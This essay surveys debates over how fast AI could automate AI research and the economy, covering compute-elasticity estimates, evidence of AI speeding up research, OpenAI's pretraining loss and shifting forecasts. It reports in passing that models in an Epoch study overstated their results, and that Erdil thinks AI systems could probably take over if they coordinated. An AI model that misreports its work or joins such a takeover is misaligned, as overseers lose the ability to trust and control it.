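Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies buy. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies bought so much more computation that its share of their spending rose, which suggests they can use it in place of people. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

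Their second version counts experiments instead of computation. As the best models get larger, an experiment close to their size needs more computation. The price of an operation fell during those years, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for goods used in fixed proportion, such as left and right shoes.

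The answer depends on whether a useful experiment has to grow along with the models, and the data can't settle that. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. If the first estimate were correct, taking the size of the largest models into account should not have changed it, but it did.

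Both estimates also come from years when compute per researcher was rising. In an intelligence explosion it would fall sharply, because there would be far more researchers for each chip, and no AI company has been in that situation.

### Do small experiments predict large ones?

If a company can learn what it needs from small training runs, it can do many experiments with a fixed stock of chips. But in Gundlach's comparison of Transformers with older networks, the gain from Transformers grew with the size of the training run, which suggests that some important discoveries would be hard to recognise from small runs.

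Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the separate effects of better training data and better model design. They trained language models using different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections from various years between 2019 and 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

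That is far below Ho's best guess of tenfold a year. Some of the difference could come from companies' unpublished methods or from reinforcement learning, which the experiments left out, and some from gains that only appear in larger runs. Patel and Han think better designs were valuable mainly because they made it possible to use more compute. Large training runs used to become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much of the research went into preventing this.

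This supports Erdil's view, because AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have trouble finding the problems that appear only in a much larger run, and their company would have no larger run in which to use the solutions.

The results for data are more favourable to the *AI 2027* authors. Greenblatt pointed out that automated researchers could test many improvements in data by training models on different versions and comparing them. But Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may help small models most, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Many of the improvements AI finds in small runs could therefore shrink at full size.

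When *AI 2027*'s critics talk about compute, they usually mean compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for training finished models and the supply of data as separate possible bottlenecks, so a shortage of either may delay even a discovery that holds up in experiments.

### Getting more out of the same chips

The usual reply to Erdil is that better researchers need less compute because they write fewer bugs, choose more informative experiments and make each one no larger than necessary.

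Suppose bugs spoil a fifth of a company's experiments, only one in ten of the rest is informative, and each experiment is three times as large as necessary. An AI that removed the bugs would get 1.25 times as much from the same chips. Doubling the share of informative experiments would double that, and running them at the right size would triple it again. Together, these changes would be equivalent to having 7.5 times as many chips. The ceiling would rise in proportion, from 2x to 15x at an elasticity of 0.5.

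These savings eventually run out. A company can't remove more bugs than it has, and experiments below a certain size no longer predict what will happen in a large model. Whitfill and Wu's second version allows for researchers who can learn about large models from small runs, but a fixed advantage doesn't change the elasticity. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs to avoid the limit permanently.

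Another reply is that Erdil's view requires an odd coincidence, that companies happen to have reached the exact mix of people and chips beyond which more thinking hardly helps. Human researchers clearly matter a great deal today. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling their number would speed up research by a third, but multiplying it by a million would only double the speed.

The coincidence is less suspicious because companies choose their mix of researchers and chips. If researchers without chips were nearly useless, a sensible company would stop hiring at about the point where its chips were fully occupied and spend the rest of its money on more chips. It would then always be near the point where extra thinking stops helping. The argument from coincidence works better against very low elasticities than against one of 0.8, where extra thinking could still help a lot.

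### Has AI already sped up research?

Evidence from Anthropic may rule out the lowest elasticities. Its safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as its models improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it might be about to meet this definition. Cotra (2026) discussed METR's investigation of the company in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

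Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if more research labour has doubled the speed of progress, compute can't be as strict a limit as some economists have suggested. In the worked example, a company with an elasticity of 0.5 needs unlimited labour to go twice as fast. Anthropic doesn't have unlimited labour, so for it to have doubled its speed, its elasticity would have to be higher, or chips would have to count for less than half.

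Davidson still thinks an explosion is far from inevitable. A shortage of compute could begin to slow progress later, which was always the more plausible version of the objection. Progress could also slow if important methods depend on ever larger training runs. Davidson changed this part of the forecast only slightly, but moved strongly towards an earlier date for automated AI research.

The speed-up may also have another cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's running page of notes begun in 2024, compares the companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents for this, as they were still poor. Anthropic's rate did not change then but roughly doubled in late 2025, possibly because the same method produced the same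 gain a year later.

Davidson argues that if progress doubled without much more research effort, people who doubt AI's contribution should raise their estimate of the returns to research, because each unit of effort must have achieved more than they expected. Higher returns also make an explosion more likely, but only if they last, and one very productive new method doesn't show that there will be another.

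### Can AI choose the right experiments?

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested research judgement, the skill that could do most to relieve a shortage of compute. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the results depended mainly on the model's judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute.

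If that held for all of a company's research, it would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling would rise from 2x to 4.6x. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. After another year at that rate, it would be about 37 times the best expert's, and Erdil's objection would be much weaker even at a low elasticity.

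Results on eight tasks may not carry over to a company's whole research programme, though. The leading companies' own researchers may be better than the recruited experts, and the most expensive decisions are about very large training runs, which give a model few chances to practise.

In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gave models the harder task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

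In July, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two research questions whose answers had not been published (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

The models in these two studies could run experiments, but they had trouble deciding what to try and working out what their results meant. TasteVal suggests that this judgement is improving fast on shorter tasks. A company that gave its chips to a million AI researchers might waste most of its computing power until their judgement improves on open-ended tasks too.

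Public records of software progress suggest the same thing. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected seven long-running series in August, including ones for chess programs, file compression and the training of small language models, and none had clearly sped up. The chess program Stockfish had gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and its developers credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had made five contributions, which produced a fairly small share of the total improvement.

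A shortage of chips can't easily explain this. In another of the contests, competitors train a program to recognise small pictures, and the record time is about two seconds on a single chip, so anybody can run thousands of attempts. AI set that record, cutting the previous time by about 23%, but human competitors had made improvements of that size before. Either the models produced few good ideas, or people had already found most of the possible improvements.

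AI companies may be making faster progress in private. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped make its models over 15% more efficient at generating text. Such gains can be less impressive than they sound. In an older example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system sped up one important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, but this cut the total training time by only 1%.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

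The most striking data on progress inside a company appeared in November. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of a model that has read "I really like" and has to predict "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right word, averaged over the whole text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 60% gives 0.51.

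OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published this measure for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is METR's analysis of the figures. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code had been rising by about 2% a year, and has since risen at a rate of about 17% a year.

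The *AI 2027* authors could see this as the start of the loop they described, since it began soon after coding agents became good enough for everyday use. A shortage of compute should also matter most in pretraining, because the experiments are so large. And each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in compute than the one before.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may have fixed its problems, applied everything its human researchers had learned in the meantime, and then trained larger models on chips it hadn't been able to use well before. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have included this as the default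 explanation.

The earlier figures support this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The improvement began with GPT-5.3, and by autumn the loss had fallen about as much as it would have in five years at the old rate. But the old rate was low partly because OpenAI was stuck, which makes it a poor guide to how much two years of saved-up research could do.

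Pachocki's expectations also suggest that AI's largest contribution is still to come. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. That doesn't rule out a smaller contribution in 2026.

Part of the sudden change could come from how it was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. GPT-4o also splits text into tokens differently than GPT-4 does, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that. Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts that measurement explains the pattern.

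Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and noted that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. In 2026, loss may have shifted without a matching shift in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of capability stayed on trend when loss did not. METR's researchers hypothesized that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

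Erdil could accept that pretraining has sped up sevenfold and keep his forecast, since he defines a software-only singularity as a speed-up without much more compute. The loss of OpenAI's models depends on hardware as well as software, and OpenAI has been rapidly adding chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models is growing fivefold a year. If OpenAI's newest models have a lower loss than GPT-5.2 simply because they used far more compute, that would be evidence for Erdil's view that progress depends on chips.

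Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates. If GPT-6.2 took only slightly more compute than GPT-5.2, most of the improvement must have come from better methods and data. Outsiders would still need to know whether people or AI had developed them.

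## What would be automated first, AI research or the wider economy?

The *AI 2027* authors expect AI to speed up AI research on roughly the chips that companies already have, so that research races ahead while most offices carry on as before. The Mechanize founders think faster progress will have to wait for more chips, data and factories, which only a much larger economy can supply.

| | Research first (*AI 2027* authors) | Economy first (Mechanize founders) |
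|---|---|---|
| How it starts | AI companies automate their own coding, then the rest of their research | Companies of all kinds use AI for a growing share of ordinary work |
| What speeds up AI progress | AI researchers improve the software | Companies invest the extra output in chips, data and factories |
| When AI takes over AI research | Before most other jobs | After a large share of other jobs |
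| What most workers notice | Little at first, then a great deal at once | Waves of job losses over years or decades |

### Where the economic value is

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Barnett and Erdil set out the economic case that the wider economy would be automated first. Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year. Private companies' research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that and public research for roughly the same amount, so research explains only about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

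Barnett and Erdil estimate that 1% more labour raises US output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of 1% more research. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Most of the revenue from an AI that could do any job would therefore come from work outside research. Companies keep only part of the benefit of the research they do, which gives them less reason to use AI for it.

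The figures may understate what research contributes. Barnett and Erdil mention an influential study that attributes all productivity growth to research. By its estimates, 1% more research would raise output by about 0.3%, half as much as 1% more labour would. But even if Barnett and Erdil's own figures are right, they measure economic value, while *AI 2027* is about what gets automated first. Research that made AI much more capable could come first and cause most of what followed, while earning little money itself.

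Barnett and Erdil therefore need a separate argument about AI research. Part of it is that compute for experiments is scarce. They borrow an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from US manufacturing, where machines are an imperfect substitute for workers, and calculate that a software-only explosion would then end before software became ten times as efficient. They admit that nobody has a good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

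### Is research harder than other office work?

Barnett and Erdil also argue that a researcher's job involves much more than reasoning. They went through 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that six need only abstract reasoning, which they took to include writing, coding and mathematics. Only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The rest include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. Barnett and Erdil got similar results when they had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research jobs.

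But AI researchers do remote work and don't handle tissue samples, so the laboratory tasks are a reason to expect slow progress in medicine and very little evidence against *AI 2027*. The remaining argument is that AI researchers also run long projects, use complicated software and work with colleagues. Erdil concludes that their job shouldn't be much easier to automate than remote work in general.

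Even if he is right, AI research could be automated first. Two jobs that are equally hard to automate can be automated years apart if companies put most of their effort into one. AI companies know more about AI research than about any other job, and they own detailed records of how their staff do it. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models are especially good at this work because the companies are trying so hard to make them good at it.

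*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to Barnett and Erdil, adds that few regulations require AI research to be done by humans, and that good ideas help research more than bad ones hurt it. A researcher who is brilliant one time in ten and wrong the other nine may be very valuable, while a surgeon with that record would be dangerous. This advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, because finding out which ideas are bad takes compute.

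If companies concentrate on research, other workers may get less warning. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that teachers and fiction writers will experience automation more abruptly than researchers. For a year or two, the best engineers would work on abilities that speed up research, and public models would be much worse at other jobs than they could be with some engineering effort. Once the companies turned to those jobs, the models would quickly improve at them.

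So far, events look more like AI research being automated before the wider economy. Anthropic's models may be improving at about twice the old rate, while AI's effect on jobs still looks small. If AI caused that doubling, the doubling would contradict Erdil's expectation that algorithmic progress would not speed up substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. But AI has not fully automated either research or ordinary office work.

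### Faster workers at a higher price

Erdil expects that the first AI able to do all remote work will not be much faster than people at most of it. Some readers of his essay objected that companies can pay to make AI work faster, which they saw as one of the biggest differences between AI and people. In 2025, companies could already run models more than ten times as fast by spending more.

Suppose the first AI able to do any remote job costs $100,000 for each year of human work it does. It would replace an AI researcher who earns $1 million, but not a bookkeeper who earns $50,000. Now suppose the AI can do the same work ten times as fast for three times the price. The researcher's employer could then finish a year-long project in about five weeks and pay $300,000 for each researcher's work, still far less than the salary, while the bookkeeper's employer would have no reason to pay for that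 speed.

The first capable AI workers would therefore work where speed and talent are worth most. By the time AI was cheap enough to do everybody's bookkeeping, very fast AI researchers would already have been improving it, and it would probably be far better than people at most things. On this view, there may never be a time when AI does every remote job at about the human level.

The readers supported this with a thought experiment about a world where the cleverest person is only as clever as today's median person, and everyone thinks 50 times more slowly. Technology would surely advance much more slowly there. If so, a few hundred thousand AI workers that were far cleverer than any person and thought 50 times as fast should make many fields advance much faster than they do now. They would do as much work as more than ten million people, even without counting the advantages of being cleverer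 and finishing sooner.

Erdil had anticipated part of this. He accepted that companies with limited computing power might use it to replace the most productive workers instead of average ones, and that AI has other advantages, such as being trained once and run as many copies. He replied that AI already had these advantages in 2025 and still brought in only about as much revenue per chip as the average person produces. But revenue measures what customers pay, which can be much less than the work is worth to them. Renting a chip with about as much computing power as a brain cost around $2 an hour, and competition between suppliers can keep the price near that level however useful the chip becomes.

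### What would hold fast workers back?

Erdil's side could accept the thought experiment but reject its conclusion. Slowing researchers down might badly delay progress, even if faster researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips and experiments.

Patel tested this view in an interview by asking Erdil what would happen if the world gained a million people like the mathematician John von Neumann instead of a million ordinary people. Erdil agreed that the von Neumanns would have a much greater effect on growth. But he and Besiroglu think that clever workers also need suppliers, materials, customers and a lot of trial and error. The idea of a light bulb was simple, but Edison had to test many filaments and then build power stations and lines before people could use one at home.

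Kokotajlo had tried to estimate how much a shortage of chips would slow research by asking AI researchers how much progress they would make with a thirtieth of their compute. By Patel's account, they said about a third of their usual progress. AIs that did research and thought 30 times as fast as people, on the same chips, would have a thirtieth of the compute for each day's thinking, so these answers imply that research would still go ten times as fast. Erdil replied that a researcher with few chips still benefits from the discoveries of others who have plenty. Nobody has seen how much progress a whole industry makes with a thirtieth of its compute.

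Fast AI workers might also find ways around the physical limits. One reader of Erdil's essay imagined them designing insects that multiply like fruit flies and then combine into large robots. If a thousand one-milligram insects doubled in number every two days, they would become ten billion 100-kilogram robots in about 100 days. The designers would need simulations good enough to replace most experiments, and another reader doubted that even 200 years' worth of research would produce such simulations. Faults in a living machine may also take weeks or months to appear, however quickly its designers think.

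The scheme is very speculative, but the argument doesn't depend on it, only on whether any small part of the economy can speed up greatly while the rest does not. Software and chip design are both candidates, and *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* criticises Barnett and Erdil for leaving out chip design. AI that improved both software and chip technology would have more room to accelerate than AI that improved software alone, long before it had automated the whole economy.

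Governments might also favour narrow automation. According to the same reply, countries competing for power would gain more from automating research on AI, chips, cyberattacks and weapons than from automating shops and offices, even if shops and offices added more to national output. If so, Barnett and Erdil's growth figures could be correct but still a poor guide to what is automated first.

### How gradual automation leads to fast growth

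In the economy-first sequence, AI does more tasks, output rises, and people invest part of the increase in chips and better software, which let AI do a still larger share of tasks. Epoch AI's GATE model puts this loop into equations. The model has over forty parameters, so its results depend on many assumptions.

A much simpler version shows why growth might come late. Suppose the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, so more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another. When AI takes over half of the tasks, the people who did them move to the other half. Twice as many people then do each remaining task, so output doubles. If AI does 90% of the tasks, output is ten times as high as it was with no automation. The table assumes that AI takes over another 3% of all tasks every year.

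| Years since the start | Share of tasks AI already does | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% |
| 10 | 30% | 4% |
| 20 | 60% | 8% |
| 25 | 75% | 14% |
| 30 | 90% | 43% |

In this example, automation proceeds at a steady rate, but growth stays modest for two decades and then rises sharply. The example leaves out reinvestment, which would speed up growth. It also assumes, far too optimistically, that people can change jobs immediately and that there are always enough machines to do the automated tasks.

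Erdil made the same point about people changing jobs when Patel asked about bottlenecks. If AI automated remote work first, software engineers might become physical workers, and wages for physical work would rise. But remote jobs account for only 46% of US wages. If they make up the same share of tasks, automating all of them would raise output by about 85% in this simple economy. Explosive growth would also need robots, or some other way to automate physical work.

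Economists who study automation are more cautious. Jones and Tonetti built a growth model in which automation speeds up growth over the next 75 years, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks people still do hold output back even after fast-improving machines have taken over most of the others. Besiroglu agrees that such bottlenecks exist, but complains that economists often raise them without saying how much they would slow growth. In the simple example, the size of the slowdown depends on how long the last tasks take, and growth would never take off if AI stopped at 60% of tasks.

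An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) describes a third sequence, which begins when AI learns to improve on the job as people do. Copies of one model would work throughout the economy and pool what they learned, so a single AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. It might become superintelligent quite quickly without a software-only explosion. The wider economy would be automated first, as the Mechanize founders expect, but the change might be nearly as abrupt as in *AI 2027*.

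### After full automation

Besiroglu used the price of a chip to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. An H100 costs about $30,000 and performs about as many operations per second as a brain. If it could run software as good as the brain's, it could do work that earns Americans $50,000 to $100,000 a year, and would pay for itself in four to seven months. Its owner could then buy more chips. Besiroglu concluded that the economy might double in about a year.

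This is a rough upper estimate. It leaves out building and electricity costs, and wages would probably fall as AI workers multiplied. Erdil and Besiroglu more often talk about growth of 30% a year, which would double an economy in a little over two and a half years. Erdil suggested China around 2000 as a milder example of such growth. China built up capital and adopted new technology very quickly, but its workforce did not grow enormously, whereas an AI workforce would.

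Erdil thinks regulation is the strongest argument against expecting such growth. He said it would be reasonable to give a 10% to 20% chance that countries will coordinate well enough to prevent it.

Kokotajlo envisions faster and more concentrated change, with superintelligence and then a self-replicating robot economy within about four years of human-level AI. Patel described a version of this to the Mechanize founders, in which robot factories in a desert build more robot factories and grow by 10,000% a year while everything else stays the same.

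Erdil found this much more plausible than a software-only singularity, but still unlikely. The chip industry depends on materials and equipment from all over the world, and AI companies trained their models on text that the whole economy had produced over about 30 years. He accepted that a self-sustaining AI economy could in principle be much smaller than the world's, though probably not as small as one city. Besiroglu added that using existing markets and suppliers would be far more efficient for AI. Erdil expects fast growth to begin in particular countries or cities, mainly those whose regulations allow it, and then spread to most of the world.

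According to Patel, Kokotajlo's main concern is when AI will control more physical power than people do. Erdil didn't dispute that this would happen. He expects AI to drive most of the economy eventually, and thinks AI systems could probably take over if they coordinated to do so, though he doubts they would.

The two sides therefore expect changes of a similar size. Ten doublings make an economy about a thousand times as large, which would take ten years at Besiroglu's fastest pace and 26 years at 30% a year. If that growth began in 2045, the economy would reach that size between 2055 and 2071. In 2023, Erdil gave a date more than a century later for a thousandfold rise in energy use. Either his view has since moved much closer to Kokotajlo's, or he expects growth to slow or to need much less energy.

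The two groups still differ greatly over how much warning people would have. Barnett and Erdil expect several waves of job losses before growth takes off, and think these losses will profoundly change public opinion about AI. In *AI 2027*, only about two years pass between AI overtaking people at research and AI running most of the economy.

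## How have the forecasts changed since 2023?

Between November 2023 and April 2025, Erdil cut his estimate of the time until AI can do all remote work from 40 years to about 20. Over the same period, Kokotajlo moved his expected date from 2027 to 2028. He later moved it to December 2030, but by November 2026 he had brought it back close to 2027.

The table gives the main forecasts by person. For Kokotajlo and Lifland, AGI means TED-AI, or AI at the level of top experts. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

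| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2023 | 99% of remote jobs automatable | 2027 |
| | April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| | August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| | January 2026 | Automated Coder; TED-AI | Late 2029; December 2030 |
| | April 2026 | Automated Coder; TED-AI | Mid-2028; about mid-2029 |
| | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
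| | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Lifland | January 2024 | AGI | 2038 |
| | April 2025 | Superhuman coder; AGI | 2030; 2031 |
| | July 2025 | AGI | 2033 |
| | November 2025 | AGI | 2035 |
| | January 2026 | Automated Coder; TED-AI | Early 2032; January 2035 |
| | April 2026 | Automated Coder; TED-AI | Mid-2030; about mid-2033 |
| | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
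| Erdil | November 2023 | 99% of remote jobs automatable | About 2063 |
| | March 2025 | AI can do any remote job | About 2055 |
| | March 2025 | Economic growth above 5% a year | 2055–2060 |
| | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |
| Barnett | March 2025 | Economic growth above 5% a year | 2035–2040 |
| Besiroglu | April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2040 |
| | April 2026 | Very widespread automation | 2036–2056 (a range) |
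| Edelman (Epoch AI) | September 2025 | All cognitive tasks, as cheaply as people | 2035 |
| Sevilla (Epoch AI) | September 2025 | All cognitive tasks, as cheaply as people | Perhaps mid-2040s (most likely year 2034) |

A small part of the recent shortening may come from the AI Futures Project's decision in August 2026 to leave deliberate slowdowns out of its forecasts.

### Why the *AI 2027* authors moved later in 2025

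Kokotajlo's median for AGI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025. Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027's timing was close to this median when they started writing it. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, crediting an argument by Lifland and the forecaster Nikola Jurkovic that AI would still need time to get from doing well on benchmarks to doing real research. That August he moved it to the end of 2029 after comparing views with Greenblatt, and in November he wrote that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

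Lifland started with a much later median, 2060, in 2021. He moved it to 2050 the next year after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, and by the time *AI 2027* came out, it was 2031. He added two years in July 2025, partly because he had corrected errors in the forecasting model and partly because METR had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. He added another two in November, when early results from the new AI Futures Model gave later dates than he expected. Much of this four-year increase came from changes in the modeling, so it is weak evidence that AI progress had slowed.

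### How the press exaggerated the retreat

Several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and *The Washington Post*, covered the new model around the start of 2026. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists mistakes in this coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of AGI or a similar milestone in 2027. Several also compared 2027, the year the authors had considered the single most likely, with the new model's date when every input was set to its median.

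A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its most likely year, and a single run of the model on median inputs can give a third date. The model's website showed results from Lifland's inputs by default, and reporters also mistook these for Kokotajlo's view.

Compared like for like, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about two and a half years later than in April 2025, and Lifland's was about three and a half years later. The authors accept that they had not displayed their old medians prominently. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had added a note to *AI 2027* in November explaining that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later, but more people were always going to see the scenario's title than the note.

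In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 that January. His median in January was actually December 2030, and by October he had moved it earlier.

### Why they moved earlier in 2026

In April, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's reasons included a new version of METR's time-horizon tests, which showed faster growth, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which had kept up the pace. Both forecasters had assumed that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now used 4 months and Lifland 4.5.

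Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings in task length, so if each doubling takes four months, the change brings the date forward by about six months.

Revenue supported the same conclusion. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion in February, nine months after its release. The authors also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research even sooner than the authors did.

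The August revision mostly changed the method, adding coding uplift and revenue to time horizons, and moved the dates only slightly earlier. The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. *AI 2027* does not reach that speedup until about five months later. All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows things down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates of the group, gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

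Lifland's change is more striking. In April he expected AI to take over coding in mid-2030, but seven months later he expected it to take over research, which is harder, by the end of 2027. The authors published quickly because they thought the news was urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion. METR's estimate is a larger source of uncertainty, because METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. The case for the revision would also be weaker if Anthropic's acceleration had a separate cause, such as a late gain from reinforcement learning.

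### The slower camp

Erdil first revised his median from 40 years to 30, mainly in response to AI revenue. AI's mathematical ability and revenue had outpaced his forecasts by a factor of about two or three. In a comment on *AI Timelines*, the 2023 dialogue, he explained that he had not cut his median by as much because he thought progress in agency and in staying coherent over long tasks was still roughly on its old trend.

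His median fell by another ten years between March and April 2025. He gave the April figure alongside the revenue calculation, whereas in 2023 he had described his median as essentially the odds he would accept on intuition. This drop, like Lifland's retreat, may be due more to a new method than to new events. The April median of 20 years is his latest in the table, but in 2026 he said events had moved about as fast as in the fastest 20% to 25% of cases he had imagined.

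Barnett's forecast is hard to compare with the others because it concerns economic growth. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* converts his 10 to 15 years into 2035 to 2040, which is 20 years earlier than Erdil's dates for the same milestone. Someone who expects growth to follow automation by several years could accept Barnett's forecast and still expect most remote work to be automatable around the early 2030s.

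Besiroglu repeated the founders' position at a Stanford conference in April 2026, when he was still running Mechanize. According to Stanford GSB's *Stanford Leadership Forum Showcases Lessons from the Global to the Local* (2026), he expected automation to advance gradually for about five years and then accelerate, with very widespread automation in one to three decades. An unofficial write-up of the panel, *Stanford Leadership Forum 2026* (2026), reports that he thought AI would take a couple of decades to do everything a software engineer can do, and that Mechanize was trying to hire about fifty junior engineers that year.

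By the same account, he expected the economy to spend more on compute than on human workers within one to three decades. American workers earn about $18 trillion a year, roughly 40 times Nvidia's current annual sales, so this forecast is bold by most standards. His older estimate of about 2040 for remote work falls within the new range. He disagrees with the *AI 2027* authors about the next few years, since he expects no drastic acceleration before about 2031 and they expect one in 2027.

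### Epoch's current researchers

Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, published the forecast *AI in 2040* in September 2025. Edelman gave 2035 as the year when AI could do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people, with a 90% range from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. Sevilla's most likely year was 2034, but his median was perhaps a decade later because he saw more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up.

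Sevilla based his 2034 forecast on a rough calculation of training compute. He expected the largest training run in 2030 to use about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest in 2025. A model trained with that much compute would write nearly all code and solve hard scientific problems, but it would still struggle with some tasks. It might, for example, lose track of a strategic situation. He guessed that doing these tasks well would require another hundredfold increase in compute, which would take about four more years as data centres became slower to build.

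Like Erdil, both thought that better algorithms depend closely on compute for experiments. One of them added that if automated researchers did not need that compute, something like the ending of *AI 2027* would follow within a year. Their disagreement with the scenario is therefore largely about whether algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments.

Sevilla also thought the most likely outcome was that AI would do most of the work of solving one famous problem in mathematics or physics by 2030. Edelman would not have been surprised if that problem was the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers. They expected AI companies to earn several hundred billion dollars a year by 2030. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had combined annualized revenue of about $150 billion.

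### How *AI 2027* has scored

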